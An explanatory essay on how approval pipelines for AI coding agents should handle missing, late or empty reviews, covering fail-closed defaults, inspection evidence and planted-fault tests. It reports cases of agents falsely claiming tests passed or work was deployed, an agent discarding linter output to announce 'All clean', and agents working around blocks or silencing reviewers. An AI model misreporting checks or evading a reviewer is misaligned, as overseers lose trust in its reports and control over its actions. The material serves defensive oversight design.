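Whether the pipeline records a blocked command as "rejected" or "not reviewed" matters mainly because people and agents should respond to the two differently.

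Suppose an agent wants to download a library. After a denial, Codex usually instructs the agent to find a safer approach, which is good advice if the library is malicious. But if the reviewer only timed out, the same advice might lead the agent to drop a good library and write an inferior replacement, when it only needed to ask again.

An agent that learns its command was not judged unsafe may treat the block as a technical glitch and look for a way around it. Anthropic's message for filtered reviews partly addresses this by directing the agent to other work. A good message after a timeout would probably say that the command has no approval, that the agent may request another review, and that it must not try to get the same effect another way in the meantime.

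People also need to be able to tell a rejection from a missing verdict. One of Anthropic's gateway products, which companies use to manage their staff's access to Claude, blocks requests in both cases but shows different messages. An employee who reaches a spending cap sees "spend limit reached" and can ask for a higher cap. When the gateway can't read its spending records, the employee sees "spend limit unavailable", and Anthropic advises telling the operator if the problem persists. If both cases produced the same message, some employees would ask for a higher cap when the real problem was that the gateway couldn't read its records.

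Merging the labels would also distort the statistics. In the earlier example with a 20-second deadline, the reviewer would deny about 96 of the 9,900 submissions it checked, and another 100 would go unreviewed. A team that counted both as denials would see about 196 and might conclude that its reviewer was twice as strict as it was. The team might then loosen the policy, which would not fix the timeouts and would let through some commands that the reviewer was right to stop.

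Auditors may also want to know whether a decision was an approval, a denial or a timeout. Vaughan (2026), in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, warns that companies using Codex can lose this record unless they set up their logging to capture the reviewer's output. A company would then have trouble proving that a reviewer examined every risky command.

The label is easiest to lose when one program passes a result to another. Claude Code can delegate part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that reports back when it finishes. Before version 2.1.199, if a subagent failed because of an error such as a usage limit, the main agent received the error text as though it were the subagent's finished work. Anthropic fixed this in 2.1.199, but in that version a subagent that failed after using tools and before writing any text returned an empty result, a bug fixed in 2.1.200.

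Neither fault was in Anthropic's permission checks. But a developer might well use a subagent to look for bugs in a change, and an empty result would then look like a clean review. Anthropic needed two releases to ensure that a failure was reported as a failure, even though it was working on exactly this problem.

### Verdicts that arrive late

A deadline creates another problem when the reviewer is only slow. In the example with 10,000 reviews, 100 miss the 20-second deadline, but 90 of those finish within the next 40 seconds. The pipeline then receives 90 verdicts a day for submissions it has already dealt with.

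When a pipeline fails open, a late rejection is of little use because the command has already run. At best, it can prompt someone to undo the damage. When a pipeline fails closed, a late rejection only changes the command's label from "not reviewed" to "rejected". A late approval is more useful because it could release a command that is still waiting, but that command may no longer be safe to run.

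The simplest precaution is to tie each verdict to one exact submission. Claude Code users can install small programs called hooks, which may alter a command before it runs. If a hook alters a command after the review, Claude Code can refuse to run it because the review doesn't cover the new version. Codex applies a similar rule when a user overrides one of its denials. According to OpenAI, the override covers only one retry of the exact action in the same context, and the automatic reviewer still checks that retry and may deny it again.

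Matching the text isn't always enough, because the same command can have a different effect later. Deleting a folder of temporary files may be harmless at three o'clock, but by five a colleague may have saved her work there. Late approvals therefore need an expiry time or a fresh check of the circumstances. OpenClaw, an agent program that can work with Codex, has a strict version of this rule. An approval loses its authority once the run or tool that requested it has closed, even if the time allowed for waiting hasn't run out.

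When a review may take hours, it can be better to save the work than to set a deadline. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a run that reaches a sensitive action stops and returns a record of its state, which the developer can store (OpenAI). When the decision comes, the same run continues from that point. No program has to idle and no connection has to stay open in the meantime, which would have avoided the original problem in Cursor. The developer still has to consider whether circumstances have changed while the run was paused.

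Discarding late answers is sometimes right, but the person who gave them should be told. According to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, Cursor's question panel stayed on screen and looked usable after the timeout, but submitted answers had no effect. The user would think she had instructed the agent when it was already acting without her answer. Closing the panel, or stating that the answer came too late, would at least give her a chance to stop the agent.

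Retries can leave a single submission with two verdicts. Suppose the first request passes its 20-second deadline and the pipeline sends a second, which returns an approval four seconds later. The command runs. Six seconds after that, the original request returns a rejection. Canceling the original request when the retry is sent would prevent this conflict, but the rejection would never arrive. It seems better to let the slow review finish and send any late rejection to a person, who can check whether the command did any harm.

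## When a verdict arrives but nothing was inspected

An empty review doesn't trigger the pipeline's default, because a verdict has arrived. The pipeline can treat an empty approval as a missing one only if it detects that the reviewer didn't examine what it was supposed to judge.

### Nothing, a part, or the wrong version

In the simplest case, the reviewer examines nothing. Suppose a program fails to fetch the edits in a pull request, sends a model an empty document instead, and asks it to list any bugs. The model lists none, so the pipeline approves the change.

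A reviewer may also examine only part of a submission. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents told their users with logs of what they had done. In one session, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the services the plugin needs in real use. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

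Even a careful, complete inspection produces an empty review if the reviewer looked at the wrong version. Another agent in the same study pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it covered an older version of the service, and the new one hadn't started.

Claude Code refuses to run a command that a hook has altered since the review, so an approval can't carry over to a version that was never reviewed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code may also deny later calls in the same response, and Claude can then issue each denied call again for a fresh review. GitHub applies a similar rule to pull requests. According to its *Troubleshooting required status checks*, every required check must pass on the latest commit (the most recent saved version of the change). Results for earlier commits don't count, so a developer who adds one line after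 the tests pass has to wait for them to pass again.

A pipeline can accept a rejection on much less evidence than an approval. If a reviewer reads 10 of 40 changed files and finds a password left in the code, it has good grounds to reject the change, but if it finds nothing, it has no grounds to approve the other 30 files. This is less true when the reviewer read an old version, since the fault may already be fixed in the new one.

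### "No problems found" when there was nothing to check

"Every test passed" means the same as "no test failed", so it is true when no tests run. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Programming languages follow the same convention. In Python, `all([])`, which checks whether every item in an empty list is true, returns `True`.

In mathematics, a claim about every member of an empty set counts as true. This convention is sensible there and usually harmless in programs, but it causes trouble in an approval pipeline. If a test program runs no tests, its report of "0 failures" is accurate, but a pipeline that checks only the number of failures will let the untested submission through.

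pytest, a widely used program for running Python tests, deals with the problem directly. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 conventionally means success. pytest's *Exit codes* lists 0 for a run in which every test passed, 1 for a run with failures, and 5 for a run that found no tests. Most automation treats any code other than 0 as a failure, so an empty run normally blocks the change. This protection covers only runs that find no tests at all. If pytest finds 400 tests and skips all of them, perhaps because a database they need is unavailable, it still returns 0.

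Gradle, a tool for building and testing Java programs, added a similar safeguard in version 9.0.0. Its standard test task now fails if the project contains test files and the developer has set no filters, but the task finds no tests. The aim is to catch projects whose tests use one framework while the task runs another. Developers can turn the safeguard off.

The same release also introduced a new way for a build to succeed without running its tests. Earlier versions let developers add a second test task without specifying which tests it should run, and Gradle assumed the standard ones. Version 9 dropped that assumption, and according to the upgrade guide, builds that relied on it will "silently stop executing tests". A user reported this problem, or one very like it, in the Gradle forum thread *Custom Test task not working on Gradle 9.2*. The integration tests ran normally under version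 8.14.3, but under 9.2 the task printed "NO-SOURCE" and the build succeeded in 114 milliseconds. The new safeguard didn't help, apparently because it applies to a task that runs and finds no tests, whereas Gradle skips a task that has no test files configured. This user was watching the output, but on an automated server the problem might have gone unnoticed for weeks because the build succeeded.

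GitHub goes further and counts some skipped work as successful. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job (one part of an automated workflow, such as running the tests) gets the status "Success" and doesn't prevent a merge, even if it is a required check. There is a reasonable case for this, since a job that tests the Windows installer has nothing to do when somebody fixes a typo in the manual.

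GitHub warns in its troubleshooting guide for the self-hosted edition that when a job fails, it also skips any jobs that depend on it and reports no failure for them. Suppose a project requires only its test job, which depends on a job that compiles the code. If the code doesn't compile, GitHub skips the tests, and the pull request may be free to merge. GitHub's remedy is to add the condition `always()` to the required job, so that it runs even if earlier jobs fail.

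GitHub treats a skipped workflow differently from a skipped job. If a filter skips a workflow because a change touches none of the listed files, the workflow's checks stay "Pending" and block the merge. So an engineer who moves a condition from the workflow to a job inside it may change the pipeline from failing closed to failing open, probably without meaning to.

CircleCI, a separate testing service that sends its results to GitHub, announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* (2025) that it had dropped a plan to report skipped jobs as successful. It would instead report nothing for them, so that required checks "must actually run and pass". This turns an empty review into an absent one, which the pipeline already blocks.

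Requiring at least one test to run helps, but a project that ran 412 tests yesterday and 3 today would satisfy that rule. A stronger rule compares the tests that ran with a list of required tests, or holds the change when the number drops sharply. Developers delete tests for good reasons, so someone has to keep the list current.

### Why counting tool calls doesn't work

A model that reads a change and gives its opinion doesn't produce a test count. An obvious substitute is the number of tool calls, which are the model's requests to open a file, search the project or run a command. A count of zero suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reviewer looked at nothing.

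Discarding every verdict that came without a tool call fails when the evidence is already in the reviewer's input. Codex's automatic reviewer works mainly from the transcript and, as OpenAI notes, rarely makes checks of its own. If the user has asked the agent to delete a temporary folder and the command deletes that folder, the reviewer may have everything it needs. The rule would probably discard most of Codex's sound approvals.

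There is also some evidence that a model can find errors without tools. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems that look for errors in scientific papers. One of them, SKEPTHICAL, uses calculation software and other tools on every claim it checks, and detected 80% of the numerical errors. A leading language model matched that figure in a single pass with no tools. However, nobody can tell from such a pass whether the model worked through a particular equation, while SKEPTHICAL's tools leave calculations that anyone can inspect and repeat.

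In code review, tools seem to improve the verdict as well, since a change can look fine by itself and still break code elsewhere in the project. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compared a model that saw only the edited lines with one that could also read the rest of the project and run code. The second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

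An approval should count only if the reviewer's input contained the information it depended on. In the earlier example of `python3 setup.py`, the reviewer would need to have opened the script that the command runs. A pipeline could require this for any command that runs a local file. It doesn't need to require a tool call for a command whose effects are clear from its text.

A minimum number of tool calls would also encourage token calls. If a developer added "always use at least one tool" to the reviewer's instructions, the reviewer could comply by listing the contents of a folder. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) classifies an agent's checks by what they yield. A check may expose an error, support a pass, or have "no effective result" because it doesn't finish or produces nothing usable. This catches a test command that crashes on startup, which a count of tool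 calls would accept. However, a narrow check that succeeds still counts as support for a pass, even if it leaves most of the requirements untested.

### What counts as evidence of inspection

A pipeline can most easily establish which version the reviewer received. A program computes a hash of the submission, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The pipeline stores the hash with the verdict, computes it again just before the submission takes effect, and accepts the verdict only if the two match. The program that sends out the submission should record the hash, because a model can copy a hash into its answer without reading the submission.

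The pipeline also has to verify who gave the verdict. GitHub lets anyone with write access to a project set the state of any status check, so a green mark beside "build" may not have come from the build system. A project can require that a check come from a particular app, and GitHub then doesn't count results from any other source.

A matching hash doesn't show that the reviewer read anything. To help check that, the surrounding program can also log what the reviewer opened. If a change touches 40 files and the log lists 12, the review was partial. The log is less informative when the program puts the whole submission into the model's input, because it then shows only that the text was available. Similarly, a record that a person opened a document doesn't show that she read past the first page.

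A coverage figure gives the share of the submission that the reviewer examined. For test suites, it usually means the share of the program's lines that ran during the tests, but a line can run without any test checking that it did the right thing. Even a full run of real tests can miss important problems. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that in 59% of the cases where coding agents failed to deliver what a request needed, the agent had just had a clean test run on its own machine, with a range of 47% to 77% across ten models. Some of those runs were narrow, but in a sample of 184 failures where the last test run passed and the agent claimed success, that run was the project's own test suite in 93 cases.

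Findings that cite specific lines are good evidence that the reviewer read those lines. If a reviewer reports that line 212 divides by a number that may be zero, a program can confirm that line 212 contains a division. Good submissions produce no findings, so their reviews lack this evidence. OpenAI's code reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself, according to Trębacz and colleagues, so nearly two-thirds received no comment. They warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

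A pipeline can address this by requiring citations for approvals too. A reviewer that approves a change to a login page might have to identify the line that checks the password and the test that covers it. This slows reviews, and a model could learn to fill the space with irrelevant quotations, but a person can at least spot those.

The table shows which kinds of empty approval each form of evidence can expose.

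| Evidence | Nothing examined | Only part examined | Different version examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored with the verdict | No | No | Yes |
| Log of what the reviewer opened | Yes | Yes | Only if it records versions |
| Coverage figure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Citations of specific lines | Usually | No | Sometimes |

Even good citations don't guarantee that the verdict follows from them. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle phone calls, compared model verifiers with one written in ordinary code. The model verifiers' errors included a verdict that contradicted its own quoted evidence. The code also made mistakes, such as misreading postal codes that callers had spoken.

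Finally, the pipeline needs a rule for insufficient evidence. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a program that checks whether recorded evidence is sufficient for a claim and gives no verdict when it isn't. The program distinguishes claims for which nobody specified the required evidence from claims whose evidence doesn't meet the requirement. In a pipeline, the first would be a design fault and the second a review fault. The program's results matched a manual audit in all five cases that people had labelled, which is encouraging but a very small test.

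### A reviewer's own claim to have checked

The easiest evidence of an inspection to collect is a statement from the reviewer, such as "I have read all the changes and found no problems." It is also the weakest, because a model that skipped the inspection can write the same statement just as easily.

Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports by coding agents (37.24%). That figure covers every kind of claim, including wrong explanations and fixes that didn't work, so it is not the rate at which agents falsely claim to have checked something. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had conceded after a user challenged them. Of these, 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check, and 12 credited work or results to the wrong version. These counts don't give an overall rate either, because they include only claims that users challenged.

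One of the misreported checks involved Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting problems. The agent kept only the lines of Biome's output containing "Checked". They read "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and the agent announced "All clean". A later run found a formatting error. The agent had run the check, but it had discarded the part of the output where an error would have appeared.

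Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, used a narrower measure. He gave 14 combinations of model and software the same six small coding tasks, three times each, and compared their final messages with their command logs. He counted runs in which the agent claimed that the tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the others never did. Because these totals combine all three behaviors, false claims about tests account for at most that many runs, and 18 runs is too few to say much about any one product.

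In a small experiment, *Truthgate* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, programming tasks with contradictory tests, so that no honest solution could pass them all. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs, which suggests a true concealment rate below about 8% in that setting. The instructions did affect what it claimed. When they barred it from editing the tests and included "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, although it disclosed the failing tests each time. A similar sentence is easy to add to a reviewer's instructions.

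It isn't clear whether newer models are more reliable here. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the documentation Anthropic published with that model, thezvi judged that the model's honesty had improved, especially when it worked as an agent. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Neither statement includes a rate for false claims of verification.

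Most of these figures concern agents describing their own work. A separate reviewer has no task of its own to finish, so it may make fewer false claims. Still, 37% is high enough that a pipeline shouldn't accept a reviewer's claim that it checked the work without comparing that claim with a log.

Honest reports also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding-agent sessions and found that the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. That is reasonable for a summary, since few users want to read about every file the agent opened. But it means that even a completely true summary from a reviewer can't replace a log.

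A second model could compare the reviewer's claims with the log, but the results depend heavily on the method. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model had accepted 66 claims, and the human coder rejected 37 of those, so they drew no conclusions from that measure. Yang and colleagues did much better with a detector that works through the known types of discrepancy and has to quote its evidence. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. The researchers scored the detector against their own labels, and both studies drew on the same collection of sessions, so a team with different users would need to test it again.

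Inspecting the result directly is often better. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that examines the computer after an agent has finished operating it. In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other verifiers passed the run, but this one found the extra clips in the app's stored files. In another, it confirmed a success that both others had marked as a failure. A pipeline can inspect the result before approval only if it can first try the action somewhere harmless, such as on a copy of the data.

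### Planting faults to see whether anyone is looking

A team can also test a reviewer by planting submissions with known faults among the real ones. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of the planted faults. If the attempts are independent, the chance of it missing three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A reviewer that approves everything unread will always miss all three, so three misses in a row are 1,000 times as likely from that reviewer as from a careful one.

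The chance that the reviewer isn't looking also depends on how likely this was before the three misses, so the misses don't make it 99.9% certain. They would raise an initial estimate of 1 in 100 to about 91%, but an estimate of 1 in 1,000 only to about 50%. Either result would justify holding the reviewer's approvals while somebody investigates.

The 90% figure has to come from faults of the same difficulty. If a careful reviewer catches only half of them, it will miss three in a row one time in eight. Even half may be too optimistic for people, since the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts refused only 13.6% of the planted commands. The faults should also differ from each other, because a reviewer that doesn't understand one kind of bug will miss it all three times, even if it has read the code.

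Waiting for three misses in a row works poorly in a large pipeline. Suppose a team handles 30,000 changes a day, as Anthropic does, and plants one fault for every 100 changes. Even a careful reviewer who misses only 10% of the 300 planted faults will miss three in a row about once every four days. It is more useful to count the day's misses, which should total about 30 for this reviewer and fall between 20 and 40 on most days.

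The total can also reveal a reviewer that skips some submissions. If it starts approving a fifth of them unread, perhaps because they are too long, its catch rate drops from 90% to 72%. It misses about 84 faults a day instead of 30, which is hard to overlook. Three planted faults would rarely expose this reviewer, since it would miss all three only about 2% of the time.

A reviewer that rejects everything unread would catch every planted fault, so the team also needs to plant harmless submissions and count how many the reviewer rejects.

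A pipeline that tests its reviewer with planted faults has to stop those submissions whatever the verdict, or the test will eventually damage something. Anthropic's experimenters avoided this risk by changing only the text of the prompt. The faults also have to look ordinary, because a reviewer that recognises them as planted will pass the test without being careful about anything else.

Unlike a hash or a log, this test can't show whether the reviewer inspected any particular submission. After a failed test, the team has to decide which earlier approvals to recheck. It makes sense to start with those made since the reviewer last caught a planted fault, although a reviewer that inspects only some submissions could have made empty approvals before then too.

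### People who sign without reading

After the 2008 housing crash, US courts dealt with many empty reviews by people. In many states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims personal knowledge of the loan records. In 2010 it came out that employees of large mortgage companies had been signing these affidavits by the thousand without checking the records, a practice that became known as "robo-signing".

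The affidavit was useful to the court only because the signer swore to know what the records showed. That was the reviewer's own claim to have checked, and the oath did not make it true. The companies replied that the underlying figures were generally accurate. Perhaps most were, but a judge couldn't tell from the affidavits which ones were wrong. Several companies suspended foreclosures while they reviewed their paperwork, which amounts to failing closed. As with Cigna's denials, blocking the submission protected the person it was directed against. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It required signers to base their affidavits on their own review of the records.

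European data-protection law addresses a related problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU regulators said that a company cannot avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer proposes. Human oversight must be meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the test of "meaningful human involvement" into legislation.

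Under this standard, an empty human review counts as no human review. The standard also requires that the reviewer was able to change the outcome, which a log can't establish. An employee who reads every page of a loan application but isn't allowed to overrule the computer has not made the decision. A company can check this before any reviews take place by asking who may reject a proposal and whether they have the training to judge one.

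The rule covers decisions about individuals, so it won't apply to most code changes. It also doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of proposals the reviewer must overturn.

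## The argument for rejecting, premise by premise

Once a pipeline has established that a review is missing or empty, it has no valid verdict and must apply its default. The argument for making that default a rejection has five premises:

1. Letting a harmful submission through costs more than stopping a harmless one.
2. Reviews go missing more often when the submission is harmful.
3. Whoever makes the request may be able to make the review go missing.
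4. People notice wrongful blocks, but they often don't notice wrongful approvals.
5. The pipeline can still approve a rejected submission later.

The four tests of the safe side draw on some of the same considerations as this argument, but they can't settle a close case. A short calculation can settle one and show how much the conclusion depends on each premise.

### The point at which rejecting loses less

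Let q be the probability that a submission is harmful, given that no verdict arrived. Let L be the loss from a false approval and D the loss from a false rejection. Approving an unanswered submission has an expected loss of qL, because it does damage only if the submission is harmful. Rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − q)D. Rejecting is therefore better when

qL > (1 − q)D, or equivalently q > D/(D + L).

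If a false approval is 50 times as bad as a false rejection, a team should reject any submission whose probability of being harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore reject a submission that is 97% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) similarly argues that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version for medicine, in which a doctor treats a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

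To find q, a team needs the base rate b, which is the share of all submissions that are harmful. It also needs the share of harmful submissions that go unanswered, h, and the share of harmless ones that do, g. Bayes' rule then gives

q = bh / (bh + (1 − b)g).

Suppose a pipeline receives 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are harmful, and the reviewer fails to answer 2% of them at random. That leaves 2 harmful and 198 harmless submissions unanswered, so q is 1%, the same as the base rate. With L = 50 and D = 1, approving all 200 loses 100 in total, or 0.5 each. Rejecting them loses 198, or 0.99 each, so approving is better.

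Now suppose the reviewer still fails to answer on 2% of the harmless submissions but on half of the harmful ones. Then 50 harmful and 198 harmless submissions have no answer, and q is about 20%. Approving them all would lose 2,500, or 10.1 per submission, while rejecting them all would still lose 198, or 0.8 per submission. The loss from each kind of error and the base rate haven't changed, so the decision in this example depends entirely on whether the reviewer fails more often on harmful submissions.

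The link doesn't have to be anywhere near that strong:

| Harmful submissions unanswered | q | Loss from approving | Loss from rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4% | 2.0% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 4.8% | 2.40 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 20.2% | 10.08 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 33.6% | 16.78 | 0.66 |

Rejecting becomes the better default once harmful submissions go unanswered about twice as often as harmless ones.

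A submission that is risky enough to need a review is not necessarily too risky to run without one. Suppose the reviewer in this example, when it answers, stops 90% of harmful submissions and wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones. The average loss per submission is then about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for approving everything and 0.99 for rejecting everything. The review is well worth having, but if it is missing for reasons unrelated to harm, approving still has a lower average loss than rejecting.

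### What the two mistakes cost

The premise that a false approval does more harm than a false rejection is true of many submissions but clearly false of others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example of each. Doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very likely, because waiting can be fatal. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung, because the treatment is so toxic. Withholding treatment until a test result arrives, like rejecting a submission until a review arrives, is sensible for chemotherapy but dangerous for malaria. An urgent rollback is more like the malaria case.

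The best reply is to set the costs separately for each kind of submission instead of using one pair for all of them. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $100 payment, L is $120 and D is $22, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $5,000 payment, the threshold falls to about 2.3%, so a 5% chance of fraud should stop the larger payment but not the smaller one.

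L and D are each the difference between two outcomes, and both are easy to miscalculate. L for the $100 payment is $120 because the bank loses the $100 and misses the $20 benefit of catching the fraud. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, if an agent spends an hour preparing a harmful change, that hour is spent whether or not the pipeline blocks the change, so it doesn't belong in L.

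The chance of approving a submission later makes D smaller, because a false rejection then only delays the submission. But some submissions never come back, because the person gives up, the agent takes another route, or the deadline for a bid passes. Suppose the delay is a loss of 1, the submission is worth 20, and one wrongly rejected submission in ten is lost for good. D is then 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 3, and the threshold rises from 2% to 5.7%. In the table's row where harmful submissions go unanswered 10% of the time, q is 4.8%, which is below the new threshold, so approving becomes the better default.

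A team can improve that number, though. Far fewer submissions will disappear if the pipeline keeps blocked ones in a queue and reviews them once the reviewer is working again. The premise therefore depends partly on the pipeline's design, and a team whose pipeline discards whatever it blocks can't rely on it.

Damage often continues until somebody notices the mistake, so slow detection increases L. Suppose a bad change corrupts customer records, causing a loss of 5 a day. If the team notices after ten days, L is 50. If it takes a hundred days, L is 500 and the threshold drops to 0.2%. The 1% base rate is then well above the threshold, so the team should reject unanswered submissions even if silence is unrelated to harm.

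Saltzer and Schroeder expected wrongful refusals to come to light quickly, but Cigna's patients are a counterexample, and so are agents that quietly work around a block. Even if a pipeline logged both its blocks and the approvals it gave when a review was absent or empty, the blocks would get more attention, because only blocked submissions leave someone waiting who has a reason to read the log and dispute an entry. The premise is fairly safe where the requester knows what she asked for and can complain, but weak elsewhere.

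### Whether silence is a sign of harm

Harmful submissions can be more likely to get no verdict even if nobody intends it, as is probably the case when a conversation is too long for Claude Code's reviewer. But most missing verdicts probably come from outages, which affect all submissions equally. In a complete outage, h and g are both 100%, so q equals the base rate. With a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 2%, the calculation favours approving.

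A pipeline can often tell an isolated failure from an outage by checking the other reviews it sent out at the same time. In the earlier example, 50 of the 248 unanswered submissions were harmful. Suppose an outage leaves another 400 unanswered, four of them harmful. Across all 648, q is about 8%, and if the team had to use one default for all of them, it would reject. But q is 20% for the isolated failures and 1% for the outage failures. On these numbers the team would lose less by rejecting the first group and approving the second, as long as nobody can cause an outage or wait for one.

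Harmless submissions could even miss the deadline more often than harmful ones, because they may take longer to review. A reviewer that finds a password in the first file can reject the change immediately, but it has to read every file before it can approve. With h at 1% and g at 2%, q is only 0.5%, so silence is weak evidence that a submission is harmless.

So this premise is an empirical claim about a particular pipeline, and a team can test it by reviewing unanswered submissions afterwards. A hundred would be enough to tell a q of 20% from a q of 1%, since the team would expect to find about twenty harmful submissions in one case and one in the other. Telling 2% from 1% would take a thousand or more. Any harmful submission that the later review misses will make the estimate of q too low.

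### When the requester can cause the silence

The premise that some requesters can cause silence gives a reason to expect the link between silence and harm even where past data don't show it. Suppose again that the reviewer fails on 2% of submissions at random, but that one in fifty harmful submissions comes from someone who can reliably stop the reviewer from answering. The share of harmful submissions that go unanswered then rises from 2% to just under 4%, which makes the two defaults equally good. If more than one in fifty harmful submissions come from such people, rejecting is better.

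Most requesters are colleagues, or agents working for them, and have no wish to sabotage a review. But one in fifty is a low threshold, and it applies to harmful submissions, where we would expect to find saboteurs. The same concern arises with a model as reviewer whenever the author of a submission can influence whether the model returns a usable verdict.

A team considering a switch to approving on silence should estimate what q would be after the change, because q depends partly on the default. While a pipeline rejects on silence, an attacker gains nothing by silencing the reviewer for a harmful submission, so the unanswered submissions in its logs are mostly accidents. Suppose the team reviews a sample of these, finds that 1% were harmful, and calculates that approving them would lose less than rejecting them. Switching the default would then give attackers a reason to stop the reviewer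 from answering, and q could rise above 1%.

A harder objection is that the same attacker can also exploit the opposite default. If a missing or empty review counts as a rejection, anyone who can take down the reviewer can stop everybody's work. Web browsers faced both problems for more than a decade.

### How browsers came to accept revoked certificates

When a browser opens a secure page, the website presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by an organisation called a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Someone who steals the site's private key can use it with the certificate to impersonate the site, so the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check for revocation by asking the authority's server about each certificate, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The server was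 in effect reviewing the connection, as a reviewer in an approval pipeline reviews a submission.

When a browser gets no answer to a revocation check, it can refuse the certificate, which engineers call hard-fail, or accept it, which they call soft-fail. *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, describes his test of the major browsers. Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, wrote a simple program that sat between the browser and the internet, passed on connections to secure sites, and returned an error for every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari accepted the certificates without any sign of a problem. Chrome displayed a warning that it also used for a different fault, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it. Firefox on Windows removed the mark it normally displayed for a higher grade of certificate. Langley, who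 was running the test, didn't notice this until a reader pointed it out, which is some evidence that wrongful approvals are hard to see.

An attacker could easily do what Langley's program did. Someone using a stolen key through a fake Wi-Fi hotspot already has to intercept the victim's traffic, so they can also drop the revocation check. The browser then accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it works 99% of the time, but only when nobody needs it.

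An attacker who intercepts traffic close to a website's servers can impersonate the site to everyone, but usually can't block the revocation check, because it travels a different route between the user and the status server. Langley accepted in 2011 that revocation works in this case. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) describes two ways around it. The attacker can save an "all clear" answer from before the revocation and present it with the certificate, since these answers typically stay valid for days. Or the attacker can get a new certificate, because authorities often confirm ownership of a site by looking for a special page on it, and the attacker controls what the site displays.

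Langley did think soft-fail was worthwhile for signed programs. An attacker who emails a malicious program doesn't need to control the victim's network, so having to block a revocation check as well makes the attack considerably harder. The danger of approving on silence therefore depends on whether the people who would misuse an approval can also keep the reviewer from responding. Langley's argument here is about what attackers could do, and his test didn't measure how often anyone did it. He also pointed out in 2014 that an attacker who could intercept traffic could attack most sites more easily by stripping away the encryption.

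### Why browsers didn't simply refuse

Langley called soft-fail useless but also opposed hard-fail, because ordinary network faults would block harmless pages, attackers would take down many websites at once by flooding the status servers, and hotel Wi-Fi would stop working. A hotel's login page often needs a certificate, but the network blocks the status server until the guest logs in. A hard-fail browser couldn't check the certificate, so it would refuse to load the page. The guest then couldn't log in, and the check would keep failing. Similarly, the option to approve a submission later doesn't help if the reviewer can't answer until the submission goes through.

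Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* states the objection more bluntly, warning that with hard-fail "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage." Chung, Lok and colleagues measured how often such outages happened in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* From April to September 2018, they sent hourly requests about 14,634 certificates to 536 status servers from six locations around the world. On average, 1.7% of the requests failed, and more than a third of the servers had an outage visible from at least one location. During one two-hour outage, users at three of the six locations would have been unable to check about 163,000 of the web's million most popular domains.

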